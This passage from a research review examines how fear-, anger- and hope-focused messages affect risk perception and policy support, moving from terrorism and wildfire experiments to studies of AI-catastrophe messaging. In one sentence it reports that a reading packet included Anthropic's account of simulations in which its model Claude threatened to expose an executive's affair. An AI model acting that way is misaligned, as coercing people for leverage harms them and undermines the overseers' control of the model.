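|---|---|---|
| All events | −0.21 | 0.22 |
| Good events, such as a doubled income | −0.19 | 0.68 |
| Bad events, such as cancer | −0.22 | −0.20 |
| Ambiguous events | −0.36 | 0.51 |
| Clear-cut events | −0.14 | 0.10 (could be chance) |

Fearful people were more pessimistic about every type of event. Angry people were more optimistic about good events but more pessimistic about bad ones, so their overall optimism came from expecting good things to happen to them. Both groups were therefore more pessimistic about bad events, a category that includes an AI disaster.

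Anger may go with optimism about ambiguous events mainly because most of those events were good, so this result isn't good evidence for the prediction. Four of the seven ambiguous events were good, such as statewide recognition. When Lu and colleagues re-sorted the events using respondents' own ratings of certainty and control, six of the seven ambiguous events were good.

People prone to anger also tended to be prone to fear (a correlation of 0.54). Without controlling for fear and happiness, Lu and colleagues found that angrier people were less optimistic overall. A campaign can't hold its readers' fear constant, so this uncontrolled result may be closer to what it would see. In *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, Chambers (2024) recommended the replication for publication, and one of the replication's reviewers judged it partially successful.

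None of this research induced emotions, and experiments that did so have produced conflicting results. *Fear, Anger, and Risk Preference Reversals* (She, Eimontaite and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 160 Chinese undergraduates watched either a horror trailer or a news clip about child abuse in a nursery. Angry students then preferred riskier options in a task with real payoffs, and frightened students preferred safer ones. In a separate group of 346 students, temperament was unrelated to risky choices. The researchers had expected that Chinese norms against showing anger might weaken its effect. The results with induced emotion gave no sign of this, but the experiment had no neutral group.

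Mayiwar and Björklund found almost the reverse in three studies whose plans they published before collecting data. Temperament was related to risk taking in the expected directions among people who didn't habitually step back from their feelings. But when the researchers asked people to think about something that was currently making them afraid or angry, the fear and anger groups did not differ in their later judgments and choices.

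To find out whether anger lowers perceived danger, researchers need to compare angry people with people who feel neither anger nor fear. Mandel and Vartanian (2010), in *Bush v. Bin Laden*, did this with 120 students in Toronto. The students watched a frightening clip from *The Silence of the Lambs*, an anger-inducing clip from *My Bodyguard* or a film of abstract shapes, and then rated the threat posed by either George W. Bush or Osama bin Laden. The clips produced the intended emotions (anger averaged 5.4 out of 8 in the anger group and 1.1 in the neutral group), but neither fear nor anger changed the threat ratings.

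With only about 40 people per emotion, the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than three-quarters of a point on its seven-point threat scale. Mandel and Vartanian also acknowledge that asking people to rate their emotions may have weakened any carry-over. They cite a study by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues that used scenarios about terrorism and natural disasters. In that study, more frightened people saw a greater risk of death, but anger was unrelated to how much risk people saw. Mandel and Vartanian suggest that the difference in the American terrorism experiment may have come mainly from fear.

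Even the effect of fear looks less certain when fearful people are compared with a neutral group. Matsumoto and Wilson (2022) induced one of five emotions or a neutral state in 307 university students and then measured their willingness to take risks. The neutral group was the least willing, and emotion in general increased risk taking. *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty*, a meta-analysis of experiments, describes the evidence on the direction and size of these effects as mixed.

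### From terrorism to AI

The questions in the terrorism experiment covered the next 12 months, and the events were mostly familiar or easy to picture. An AI catastrophe has no precedent, and people disagree about whether one could happen this decade or at all. They might therefore rely more on their feelings when estimating the risk. Their estimates might also vary so much, from near zero to near certainty, that an experiment would need thousands of people to detect a change in the average.

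The cause of a future AI disaster is also less clear. After September 11, most Americans knew who the enemy was and their government was already at war in Afghanistan, so an angry person could reasonably expect somebody to act against the people responsible. People disagree about whether an AI disaster would be caused by companies, governments, criminals who misuse the systems or the technology itself. If anger lowers estimated risk by making a danger seem controllable, it should do so less when nobody appears to be in control. A version of the Larkfield message in which a court had closed the test site would give angry readers more reason to feel safe.

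Respondents in 2001 also already had strong feelings, so the researchers could ask them to write about what made them angry. Many people have no comparable feelings about AI, so a message has to give them a reason to be angry, such as a company's negligence, and that reason is also evidence of danger. The reduction in perceived risk that Lerner and her colleagues attributed to anger is therefore a poor basis for predicting how people will respond to a message that focuses on blame. There is better support for predicting that a frightening message will raise estimated risk, because fear and the message's content both tend to raise it.

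## Experiments and surveys on policy preferences outside AI

A message that makes people angry may change which policies they support even if it doesn't change how large they think the risk is. Most of the evidence comes from studies of climate change and terrorism. In the experiment that comes closest to directly comparing a catastrophe-focused message with a blame-focused one, Algan and colleagues showed Americans videos about California wildfires.

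### The wildfire experiment

Algan and colleagues ran this experiment in November and December 2024, after the presidential election, with an online panel that resembled the American population in gender, age, income and race. They excluded inattentive people and those who hadn't watched their video properly, which left 5,390 participants according to the tables in their 2025 draft, or 6,366 according to the text. The main results cover about 3,000 of them, split between a fear group, an anger group, a group that watched relaxing scenery and a control group that watched nothing. Four other groups saw facts about climate change, and most of these groups also watched one of the videos, but the draft doesn't report their results.

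The fear videos use dramatic music and written warnings, and end with a woman in a burning house talking to firefighters. The anger videos add that the fire led to 84 corporate homicide charges against PG&E and that the state's utility commission withheld evidence that would have helped the prosecution. Each group watched one video before the climate questions and a second later in the survey.

Algan and colleagues measured each answer in standard deviations from the average, then added up the results for each topic. The table shows each group's difference from the control group, with 95% margins of error calculated from the draft's standard errors.

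| Outcome | Questions | Anger videos | Fear videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| General attitudes to climate change | 3 | 0.38 ± 0.20 | 0.05 ± 0.20 |
| Support for climate policies | 8 | 0.72 ± 0.47 | 0.17 ± 0.47 |
| Support for redistributive climate policies | 2 | 0.25 ± 0.16 | 0.10 ± 0.16 |
| Willingness to change one's own behaviour | 2 | 0.23 ± 0.16 | 0.13 ± 0.16 |

The anger videos had a statistically significant effect on all four outcomes and the fear videos on none. The effects of anger were small, averaging about a tenth of a standard deviation per question, or roughly five percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. Algan and colleagues also compared these effects with the gap between Kamala Harris voters and Donald Trump voters. The anger videos moved support for climate policies by 12% of that gap and willingness to change behaviour by 24%.

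People in the anger group were more likely to support the Paris climate agreement, a ban on combustion-engine cars and a higher electricity bill in return for renewable energy. They were not clearly more opposed to expanding oil, gas and coal production.

One survey question, about how necessary it is to slow American economic growth to ease the environmental crisis, resembles a question about pausing AI. The anger videos raised agreement by 0.20 standard deviations and the fear videos by 0.06, a difference that is probably not due to chance. Theories that link anger to punishment do not predict this result, since slower growth hurts everyone, not only PG&E.

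The facts in the anger videos don't easily explain that result either. Viewers learned that a company's neglected equipment started a fire. This gives a calm person little reason to think that humans cause climate change, yet the anger group was more likely to think so. If anything, the story suggests that better maintenance would have prevented the fire regardless of the climate. Anger, or a general readiness to hold people responsible, is a more plausible explanation than it would be if the survey had asked about regulating electricity companies.

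### Did anger do more than fear?

The 2025 draft does not report a test of the difference between the two groups, which would be needed to show that anger had a larger effect than fear.

The printed figures allow a rough comparison of anger and fear. If the groups were of similar size, the margin of error for the difference between them is about the same as the margins in the table. The difference in general attitudes, 0.33, is well above that margin. The difference in support for climate policies, 0.55, is only just above it, with a p-value of about 0.02, and would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing four outcomes. The differences in support for redistributive policies (0.15) and in willingness to change behaviour (0.10) could both be due to chance.

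The fear videos may also have had an effect that the experiment was too small to detect. Their margin of error for climate policies includes effects as large as 0.64, which is close to the estimate for anger. Fear did make a significant difference on two single questions. People in the fear group were more willing to take fewer flights (0.10) and more likely to think that everyone should fly less (0.16, against 0.13 in the anger group). The combined measure of behaviour does not include the second question.

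People who watched relaxing videos of lakes and mountains scored 0.26 higher on general attitudes than people who watched nothing, a significant difference, even though the videos made them calmer and less angry. Measured against these viewers instead, the anger group's lead shrinks to 0.12 in general attitudes, which could easily be chance, and to 0.40 in support for climate policies, which could also be chance. Perhaps scenery reminds people of what they want to protect, or perhaps part of the effect comes from watching any video in a survey about climate change.

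The exclusions may also have made the control group less comparable. Algan and colleagues removed about 2,600 people, 30% of their initial sample, who couldn't play the video, skipped part of it, or couldn't say what it was about. The control group had no video to watch, so nobody in it could be excluded for these reasons. This is less of a problem for the comparison of anger with fear, because both of those groups had videos.

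### What the videos made people feel

The videos produced the emotions Algan and colleagues intended, along with several others. The table gives the change in each emotion compared with the control group, in standard deviations.

| Emotion | Fear videos | Anger videos |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 1.18 | 0.51 |
| Anger | 0.55 | 1.29 |
| Disgust | 0.23 | 1.26 |
| Sadness | 1.29 | 1.22 |

The anger videos raised disgust as much as anger, so either emotion could account for their effect. They were also more upsetting overall. When Algan and colleagues added up the four negative emotions, the total rose by 4.29 in the anger group and 3.22 in the fear group. These totals are consistent with the view that only the amount of bad feeling matters, not its kind.

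The timing adds to the uncertainty, because people answered most of the policy questions after the first video but rated their emotions just after the second. Three policy questions, including the one about the electricity bill, came later still, when the anger group had also heard about the small fine and the withheld evidence.

*The Rise of Anger* (2026), a newer version of the paper, keeps the main finding but describes it more cautiously, saying that fear has "no detectable effect" on views about climate policy. To explain the finding, it proposes that an emotional cue brings a category to mind, which then shapes how people think about a policy. For example, an angry viewer might see a carbon tax as a way to make polluters pay, while a calm one might see it as a rise in the price of petrol.

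Neither version establishes how long the effect lasts. In slides for a conference talk, Algan and colleagues wrote that the effects are probably short-lived, but that this hardly matters if public debate keeps provoking the same emotions. That is a fair reply for a subject that is in the news every day, but less reassuring for a campaign whose readers will see its message once. Respondents could also support a petition and promise part of a possible $1,000 lottery prize to environmental groups. The 2025 draft doesn't report these results, which would have shown whether angry people do more than answer survey questions.

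### Anger carried over to other policies

In their earlier experiment, on topics unrelated to fires, Algan and colleagues reinforced the mood of the PG&E videos by asking people, for example, what made them "really angry and revolted" about trade with countries such as China. This raised anger by 0.70 standard deviations and fear by 0.26. The main comparison covered 2,160 people, including a group shown relaxing videos.

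The angry group became more opposed to free trade, more restrictive about immigration and more supportive of redistribution, so anger didn't move people consistently to the left or right. Each shift was against someone, whether foreign competitors, immigrants or large companies. The shifts ranged from 11% to 15% of the gap between Trump and Harris voters.

Anger didn't increase support for the harshest measures on offer. Support for a 60% tariff on Chinese goods and for deporting millions of undocumented immigrants stayed the same. Among economic policies, support rose most clearly for a higher minimum tax on corporations and, by a smaller amount, for a ban on price gouging. Anger also didn't change people's views of democracy or strong leaders, although earlier research had linked anger to populism.

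Another group answered the angry questions without seeing the videos. Their anger rose only slightly and few of their views changed, so the questions alone can't have caused most of the effect. But no group saw the videos with neutral questions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the videos alone from the effect of combining them with the angry questions.

A message can also influence opinion by reaching more people. Algan and colleagues used a language model to label the main emotion in millions of tweets about climate change. Angry tweets received about 50% more retweets than tweets without emotion, and fearful ones about 19% more. In the analysis in their slides, angry tweets received 38% more, and the difference for fearful tweets could have been due to chance. These comparisons control for who wrote the tweet and when, but not for everything else that affects sharing, such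 as a scandal that would have spread in any tone. Retweets also mostly reach people who already follow someone sympathetic to the message.

### Policies that protect and policies that punish

The wildfire survey combined many kinds of policies. Terrorism researchers separated different kinds because the theories predict that frightened people want protection and angry people want to confront whoever is responsible.

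Leonie Huddy, Stanley Feldman and colleagues interviewed 1,549 American adults by telephone between October 2001 and March 2002 for *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies*, published in 2005. They distinguished believing that another attack was likely from feeling anxious about terrorism. People who thought the threat was high but weren't very anxious tended to support the government's policies at home and abroad, including military action. The most anxious people, a minority, were less likely to support military action and more likely to want the United States to stay out of world affairs.

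Perceived danger and anxiety therefore went with opposite views about the same war. Huddy and colleagues suggest this is because war is itself dangerous, and anxious people avoid danger. A frightening message that persuades people that a risk is high may have different effects from one that leaves them anxious. In the case of AI, a pause might seem cautious to an anxious person, so anxiety could increase support for a pause while reducing support for riskier responses, such as a race to build defensive systems first.

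Linda Skitka, Christopher Bauman and colleagues reported a national survey in *Confrontational and Preventative Policy Responses to Terrorism* (2006). People who had been angrier about the September 11 attacks were more likely to support extending the war beyond Afghanistan. People who had been more frightened were more likely to support deporting Arab Americans, Muslims and recent immigrants.

This seems to contradict the national experiment described earlier, in which anger increased support for deportation, but the two studies asked different questions. The experiment asked about foreigners without valid visas, who had broken a rule, so an angry person could see deportation as a penalty. Skitka and colleagues asked about whole groups who had done nothing wrong, and a frightened person might want them gone to feel safer. The same policy can serve as protection or punishment, depending on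 whom it affects and why, and a survey question about closing an AI company's test site would have the same ambiguity.

Both terrorism surveys are correlational, so other differences between angry and frightened people may explain their views of war.

In *Exploring the Framing Effects of Emotion* (2003), Robin Nabi proposed that an emotion can itself work as a frame, because it makes some kinds of information easier to recall and more interesting to look for. In an experiment, she led people to think about drunk driving with either fear or anger. Frightened people leaned towards policies that protect the public, and angry people leaned towards policies that punish offenders.

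Drunk driving suits this theory unusually well because the culprit is obvious, the offence is familiar, and protective and punitive policies already exist, such as roadside checks and prison. Nearly everyone contributes to climate change, however, and in the wildfire experiment anger increased support for policies that would cost respondents money. The division between protection and punishment may therefore hold best when a few wrongdoers cause the harm.

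### Blame in the financial crisis

The financial crisis falls between these cases because some people blamed particular institutions and others thought it had just happened. Wagner found that British people who blamed someone were more likely to be angry, especially if they blamed the government. What campaigners can learn from this depends on how he measured it.

In spring 2010, respondents could choose up to four of eight words to describe their feelings about the country's economy, and again for how the crisis had affected them personally. Wagner counted "afraid" and "uneasy" as fear and "angry" as anger, and calculated anger's share of the total. Someone who chose only "angry" and "afraid" scored one half. Anger made up at least half of the total for about a quarter of respondents, and more than a third never chose "angry".

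A higher share could mean that people felt more anger or less fear, so the result doesn't show that blame replaces fear with anger. People who blamed the government may have been as afraid of losing their jobs as everyone else, and also angry.

The surveys have an advantage over most research of this kind because respondents said whom they blamed at least eight months before they described their feelings, and Wagner could also account for their party loyalties and emotional tendencies in earlier years. This makes it less likely that passing anger in 2010 produced the blame. But some people may have blamed the government because they were already angry by the summer of 2009. The study also measured votes, not policy preferences, so it can't show whether angry people wanted stricter rules for banks.

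### Worry, hope and climate policy

In Smith and Leiserowitz's survey of Americans, worry, interest and hope, rather than anger, were the emotions most strongly linked to support for climate policies. Together, discrete emotions predicted support better than people's cultural values or their age, sex and income did.

Worry is close to fear, but it is milder, can last for years, and leaves people able to think about what to do. Hopeful people probably expect a response to work. The combination fits the idea that people act on a threat when they also believe in a remedy. But it doesn't show that making people hopeful would win their support, because those who already favour a carbon tax have a reason to be hopeful if they think one will pass.

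*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) illustrates how little a strong correlation between emotions and policy support can tell a campaigner about a message's effect. The experiment gave 1,654 people a personalised message about the climate from a future person or a future child, or put them in a control group. Five emotions about the future, together with the messages, explained 47% of the variation in support for climate policies. Yet the messages didn't significantly change fear, hope, guilt or motivation. People who heard from the future child felt slightly less relaxed, but with ten comparisons (five emotions and two messages), a result that weak would turn up by chance fairly often.

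Emotions and policy views were closely related in that study, but a few paragraphs of text did not shift the emotions. The wildfire videos, which had real victims and music, shifted emotions by more than a standard deviation. A written warning about AI is more like the letters than the videos, so its emotional effect could be much smaller than the video experiments suggest.

### Fear appeals and dire warnings

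Researchers have studied fear far more in health campaigns than in politics. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum, Justin Hepler and colleagues, combined 127 papers covering 248 samples and more than 27,000 people. On average, messages meant to frighten people changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, compared with messages that were less frightening or not frightening. This is about three times the effect per question of the anger videos about wildfires, though the topics and measures differ too much for a fair comparison.

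Fear appeals worked better when they stressed that a danger was severe and that the audience was personally at risk. They also worked better when they said that a recommended action would be effective and that people could do it, and when people had to act only once, as with a vaccination, instead of repeatedly, as with a diet. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of audience or message for which fear appeals backfired. Even messages that didn't say the action would work or that people could do it had a positive effect on average. This fits poorly with the extended parallel process model, which predicts denial when people feel threatened and helpless.

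Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok read the evidence less favourably in *Threatening Communication* (2013). They considered only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured behaviour. In that much smaller set, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Both reviews can be right, because an average over many studies of attitudes and intentions can be positive even if people who feel helpless don't act.

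Neither review says much about policy, where readers can't simply carry out the remedy themselves.

The best-known evidence that frightening messages about a global danger backfire comes from *Apocalypse Soon?*, which Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published in 2011. They suggested that dire warnings clash with the belief that the world is just and people get what they deserve. If global warming will ruin the lives of innocent children, either that belief or the warning is wrong, and it can be more comfortable to doubt the warning.

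Feinberg and Willer measured how strongly 97 Berkeley students believed that the world is just, and later gave them a news article about global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Students with a strong belief in a just world became more sceptical about global warming after the version with terrible consequences and less sceptical after the one with solutions. In a second experiment, with 45 people, Feinberg and Willer used a word exercise to strengthen or weaken this belief, then showed frightening videos about children and the climate. People whose belief the exercise had strengthened became more sceptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

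These samples are small, especially for testing an interaction effect. Also, only the hopeful article told readers that solutions existed, so the finding might reflect the benefit of mentioning solutions as much as the harm done by fear.

A much larger experiment gives less reason to expect a backlash, though it didn't repeat the original design. *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Frightening and depressing climate information increased people's willingness to share a climate message on social media by about 12%, more than any of the others. Support for climate policy rose most, by 2.6%, among people who wrote a letter to someone in a future generation.

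However, none of the 11 approaches made participants do more of a tedious task that led to the planting of real trees, and several made them do less. The frightening message would have looked very successful if judged by how often people shared it.

### When fear works and when anger does

Fear-based messages have worked best when the danger is personal and one simple action reduces it. Studies of political issues offer less support for using fear alone. The wildfire fear videos showed people in mortal danger but offered no remedy. Their only clear effects were on two questions about flying, which came just after the survey told people that flying harms the climate and what they could do about it. A similar question about meat showed no effect, so the pattern may be a coincidence. Frightening people about a problem that only governments can solve probably does little to increase policy support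 unless the message also names a policy and gives them a reason to think it would work.

Anger needs someone to blame, and when there is an obvious culprit, as with drunk driving or terrorism, it tends to increase support for punishing or confronting that culprit. The wildfire experiment suggests that anger can also increase support for broader policies, including some that cost the angry person money. That evidence comes from one research team, which studied one company's misconduct and measured effects within minutes.

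The two sets of wildfire videos also differed in how preventable the harm seemed. In the anger videos, PG&E could have replaced its old equipment, and the government could have punished it properly. The story of the woman trapped in her car didn't explain how the harm could have been prevented, so viewers might conclude that fires like hers are unavoidable. The anger videos may therefore have worked partly because they made the disaster look preventable. If so, a frightening message could gain some of the same advantage by explaining what would have stopped the fire, without blaming anyone.

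## Experiments with catastrophe-focused messages about AI

In a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger tested how Americans respond to a warning about AI catastrophe with and without hopeful news about preventing one. She randomly assigned 1,200 people to a control group or to one of three articles she had written.

All three articles warned that AI is advancing quickly and that future systems may become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The fear article covered only these risks, the hope article concentrated on promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article began with fear and ended with hope. Even readers of the hope article were therefore told that AI might cause a disaster. None of the articles focused on blame, so the experiment can't compare the effects of fear and anger.

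### Fear, hope and estimated risk

Participants rated existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that it wipes out humanity or does comparable permanent damage, from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). They also rated the risk of other large-scale harm, and estimated how likely each was within 5 and within 10 years. The fear article raised the ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article.

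The fear article had its clearest effects at the two ends of the scale. Among its readers, 9% chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group. If the four groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people against 6, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The share of readers choosing 1 was a third of the control group's.

Witte's model and Feinberg and Willer's climate experiments both suggest that frightening warnings can lead to denial. If the fear article had mainly produced denial, the share of its readers who rated the risk as extremely low should have risen rather than fallen.

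People found the fear article less credible than the others, and in Roniger's analysis this partly offset the effect of the fear it aroused. But low credibility could also result from existing scepticism, since someone who already thinks extinction by AI is absurd will probably rate the risk as low and the article as unconvincing.

### Fear, hope and policy

Roniger measured support for regulation by asking whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines and medical devices. All three articles raised support relative to the control group. Support was highest among readers of the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant.

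With about 300 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between two articles. If roughly 70% of readers supported the agency, the margin of error for the gap between two groups would be about seven percentage points.

People who felt more afraid were more likely to support the agency, and so were people who thought regulation would work. Roniger concluded that belief in regulation seemed to matter more than fear. The hope article strengthened that belief, and its readers found it more credible, which may explain its slight lead.

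Support for a pause followed a different pattern, with the fear article having the strongest effect. Roniger described several opinions about a six-month halt to certain AI development and then asked whether people supported one. Fear was associated with more support for a pause and hope with less. Older people and women were also more likely to support one.

Including hopeful news in a campaign may therefore raise support for licensing but lower support for a pause. A reader who learns about promising safety work has some reason to think a regulator could require it, but less reason to think development has to stop.

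The fear article doesn't seem to have made people avoid the subject. Readers of the fear article and readers of the hope article both reported stronger intentions than the control group to look for more information and start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. The effects were small, and Roniger didn't check whether anyone followed through.

She also noticed that Republicans already saw more risk in AI but were less supportive of regulating it. A message that proves the danger may not address their main objection, since someone who distrusts federal agencies can fear AI and still not want another agency.

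### One article for each emotion

Roniger asked readers to treat her results with caution. It was her first study of this kind, and she had one summer to complete it. She thought she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and she had struggled to choose between statistical methods. Both problems make chance findings more likely, particularly among the explanations of why each article worked.

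Roniger also used only one article for each emotion. She acknowledged that the articles certainly differed in more than emotion, and said this was why she asked people what they felt while reading. But she could not randomly assign those feelings, so her explanations of why the articles worked have the weakness Simonsohn described in mediation analysis.

The comparison between the articles and the control group is more reliable because it relies on random assignment. To learn whether fear itself matters, a researcher could write five frightening articles and five hopeful ones, each with different examples and arguments. If all five frightening articles raised support for a pause more than the hopeful ones did, chance differences in wording would be a much less likely explanation.

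### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics often object that catastrophe-focused messages draw attention away from problems AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and fake pornography. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, calls this the "Distraction Argument". The researchers Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a version of it in *Scientific American* in 2023, and some critics add that talk of extinction suits technology companies. Yet Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also warned that year that speculative predictions could draw attention from more immediate problems.

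Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on 10,800 people in three experiments. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 from the United States and 1,500 from the United Kingdom. The third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

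Participants saw five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone or political slant.

In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi measured what they called capability by asking how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem. They came to think that this question mixed up different judgments. In the second experiment, they asked separately how likely an outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. They used all three measures in the third.

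The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed people's answers compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three or four would reach the usual significance threshold by chance. The adjusted p-values account for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
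|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
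| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale was 7% of the range between the lowest and highest answers. In the third experiment, the effect was about 6% of the range on the five-point scale and 3% on the ten-point scale, where it was no longer significant after adjustment.

Six of the seven figures for immediate harms are positive, but they should be negative if talk of extinction distracted people from those harms. In the first experiment, the existential-risk headlines clearly increased concern about what AI could do now. People may treat a frightening headline about extinction as evidence that AI is dangerous in general.

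The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which narrowly missed significance after adjustment. It did not recur in the larger third experiment. The p-values there imply that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point scales for immediate harms is unlikely, so this null result is more informative than one from a small sample. A few headlines don't seem to make people noticeably less worried about present harms, which most participants considered more likely than existential ones.

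But the critics were also worried about attention in newspapers, research budgets and parliaments. A survey respondent can rate both extinction and biased hiring software 8 out of 10, but a legislator with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly argues that the experiments count against a simple theory of distraction in individuals but leave open how institutions set agendas, award funding and direct regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

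Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rank risks, which is closer to the choice an institution faces because moving one risk up the list moves another down, but their article reports no results for the rankings. Hoes concluded cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing distant dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

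### Eight pages of warnings

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had people read seven or eight pages, mainly to test whether describing AI in human terms, such as by writing that a model "thinks", changes readers' views. The human terms made little or no difference in the short run. To check that reading could change views at all within one session, they gave another group a set of warnings called the Doomsday packet.

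The packet contained extracts from three texts. One was an overview of catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Another was a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, leaving Google and warning about the technology. The third was a report by the AI company Anthropic on simulations in which its model Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair. The packet named companies and people but focused mainly on danger.

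Participants were Americans without a background in computer science, recruited through Prolific between January and May 2026. They answered questions about AI, read the packet, passed a comprehension test and answered questions again. Of the 100 people who received the Doomsday packet, 97 passed. Most people who see a warning in a news feed will read it far less carefully.

Afterwards, participants rated AI's impact on society 0.40 points lower and their confidence in safety testing 0.32 points lower, both on five-point scales. Their views about who is responsible when AI causes harm hardly changed.

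### How to read the Bayes factors

Hou and colleagues judged these changes with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is an effect ÷ probability of the data if there is no effect

The factor was about 37 for safety testing and 147,324 for AI's impact on society. After seeing the testing result, a person who had thought an effect and no effect equally likely should consider an effect about 37 times as likely as no effect. Hou and colleagues treated a factor above 10 as strong evidence, one from 3 to 10 as moderate and one between a third and 3 as inconclusive.

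A Bayes factor, unlike a p-value, can support the hypothesis of no effect. When participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility, the developer's average rank barely changed. The Bayes factor was 3.3 in favor of no effect, meaning the data were 3.3 times as likely if the packet didn't affect that rank as if it did. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the probability of no effect is now 77%.

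That is only just moderate evidence, and its strength depends on how large an effect the researchers expected. Hou and colleagues had to assume a range of possible effect sizes, and they used a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of a quarter of a point on the three-point ranking. If the standard deviation were half as large, the factor would be roughly 1.8, which is inconclusive.

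The scenarios also limit the finding, because they mostly concerned everyday failures, such as a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours for a restaurant or a student copying a wrong answer. A participant could finish the Doomsday packet convinced that AI companies are endangering the world and still blame the student for the copied answer.

### The missing comparison

A Bayes factor of 147,324 makes it almost certain that answers changed, but it doesn't identify the cause. Hou and colleagues compared Doomsday readers' answers with the same readers' earlier answers, not with another group's. People may answer differently the second time because they have been thinking about AI for half an hour or have guessed what the researchers expect.

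The wording of the questions also changed, except for those about society and about AI replacing human workers. For safety testing, people said before the messages how well testing could eliminate flaws, prevent hacking and protect people from harm, and afterward how well it could prevent harmful uses, false statements and unexpected outcomes. Some of the change in their average answers could be due to the new questions.

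Four other groups in the experiment answered the same questions before and after reading explanatory texts about chatbots or recommendation systems. The table compares the changes in each group's answers.

| Outcome | Doomsday packet | Four explanatory packets | Same questions both times? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive view of AI's impact on society | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 | Yes |
| Confidence in safety testing | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 | No |
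| Agreement that humans may lose control | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 | No |
| Developer's rank (1 = most responsible, 3 = least) | +0.05 | +0.01 to +0.05 | No |

On the two outcomes that changed most, the explanatory packets moved opinion in the opposite direction from the Doomsday packet. The five groups answered the same new questions, so the new wording can't explain why one became less confident in testing while the other four became more confident. The gap between the Doomsday packet and the average explanatory packet is about half a step on both outcomes. Some of that gap may exist because the explanatory packets, which included company publications about what AI can do, made readers more favourable towards it.

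After the reading, Doomsday readers were about 0.2 steps more worried about losing control of AI than people who read about chatbots. A before-and-after comparison misleadingly makes them seem slightly less worried than they were at the start, because the statements changed. The first set was easy to accept (AI can influence people's opinions, for example), while the second included the claim that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but least among Doomsday readers.

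The fall in confidence about testing may matter most for policy. A warning that AI is unpredictable can make a safety-testing law seem both urgent and useless. Hou and colleagues did not ask about any law, so they can't say which reaction would be stronger. Roniger found that support for a regulator was associated with belief in regulation, which suggests that the loss of confidence could reduce political support for such a law.

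### A talk about extinction

In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the danger of AI more capable than humans. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on that danger. He talked for 13 minutes, then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with the Harvard physics teacher Greg Kestin, who raised objections and alternative views. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

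*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 audience members estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely without outside interference. The average estimate rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

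People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard a little about it, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, 2 lowered their estimate and none raised it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have seen more merit in the objections, but two people are too few to establish a pattern.

The survey included one statement about priorities, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should rank with pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. Overall agreement could not rise much from 93%, and people can agree with this statement without supporting any particular law.

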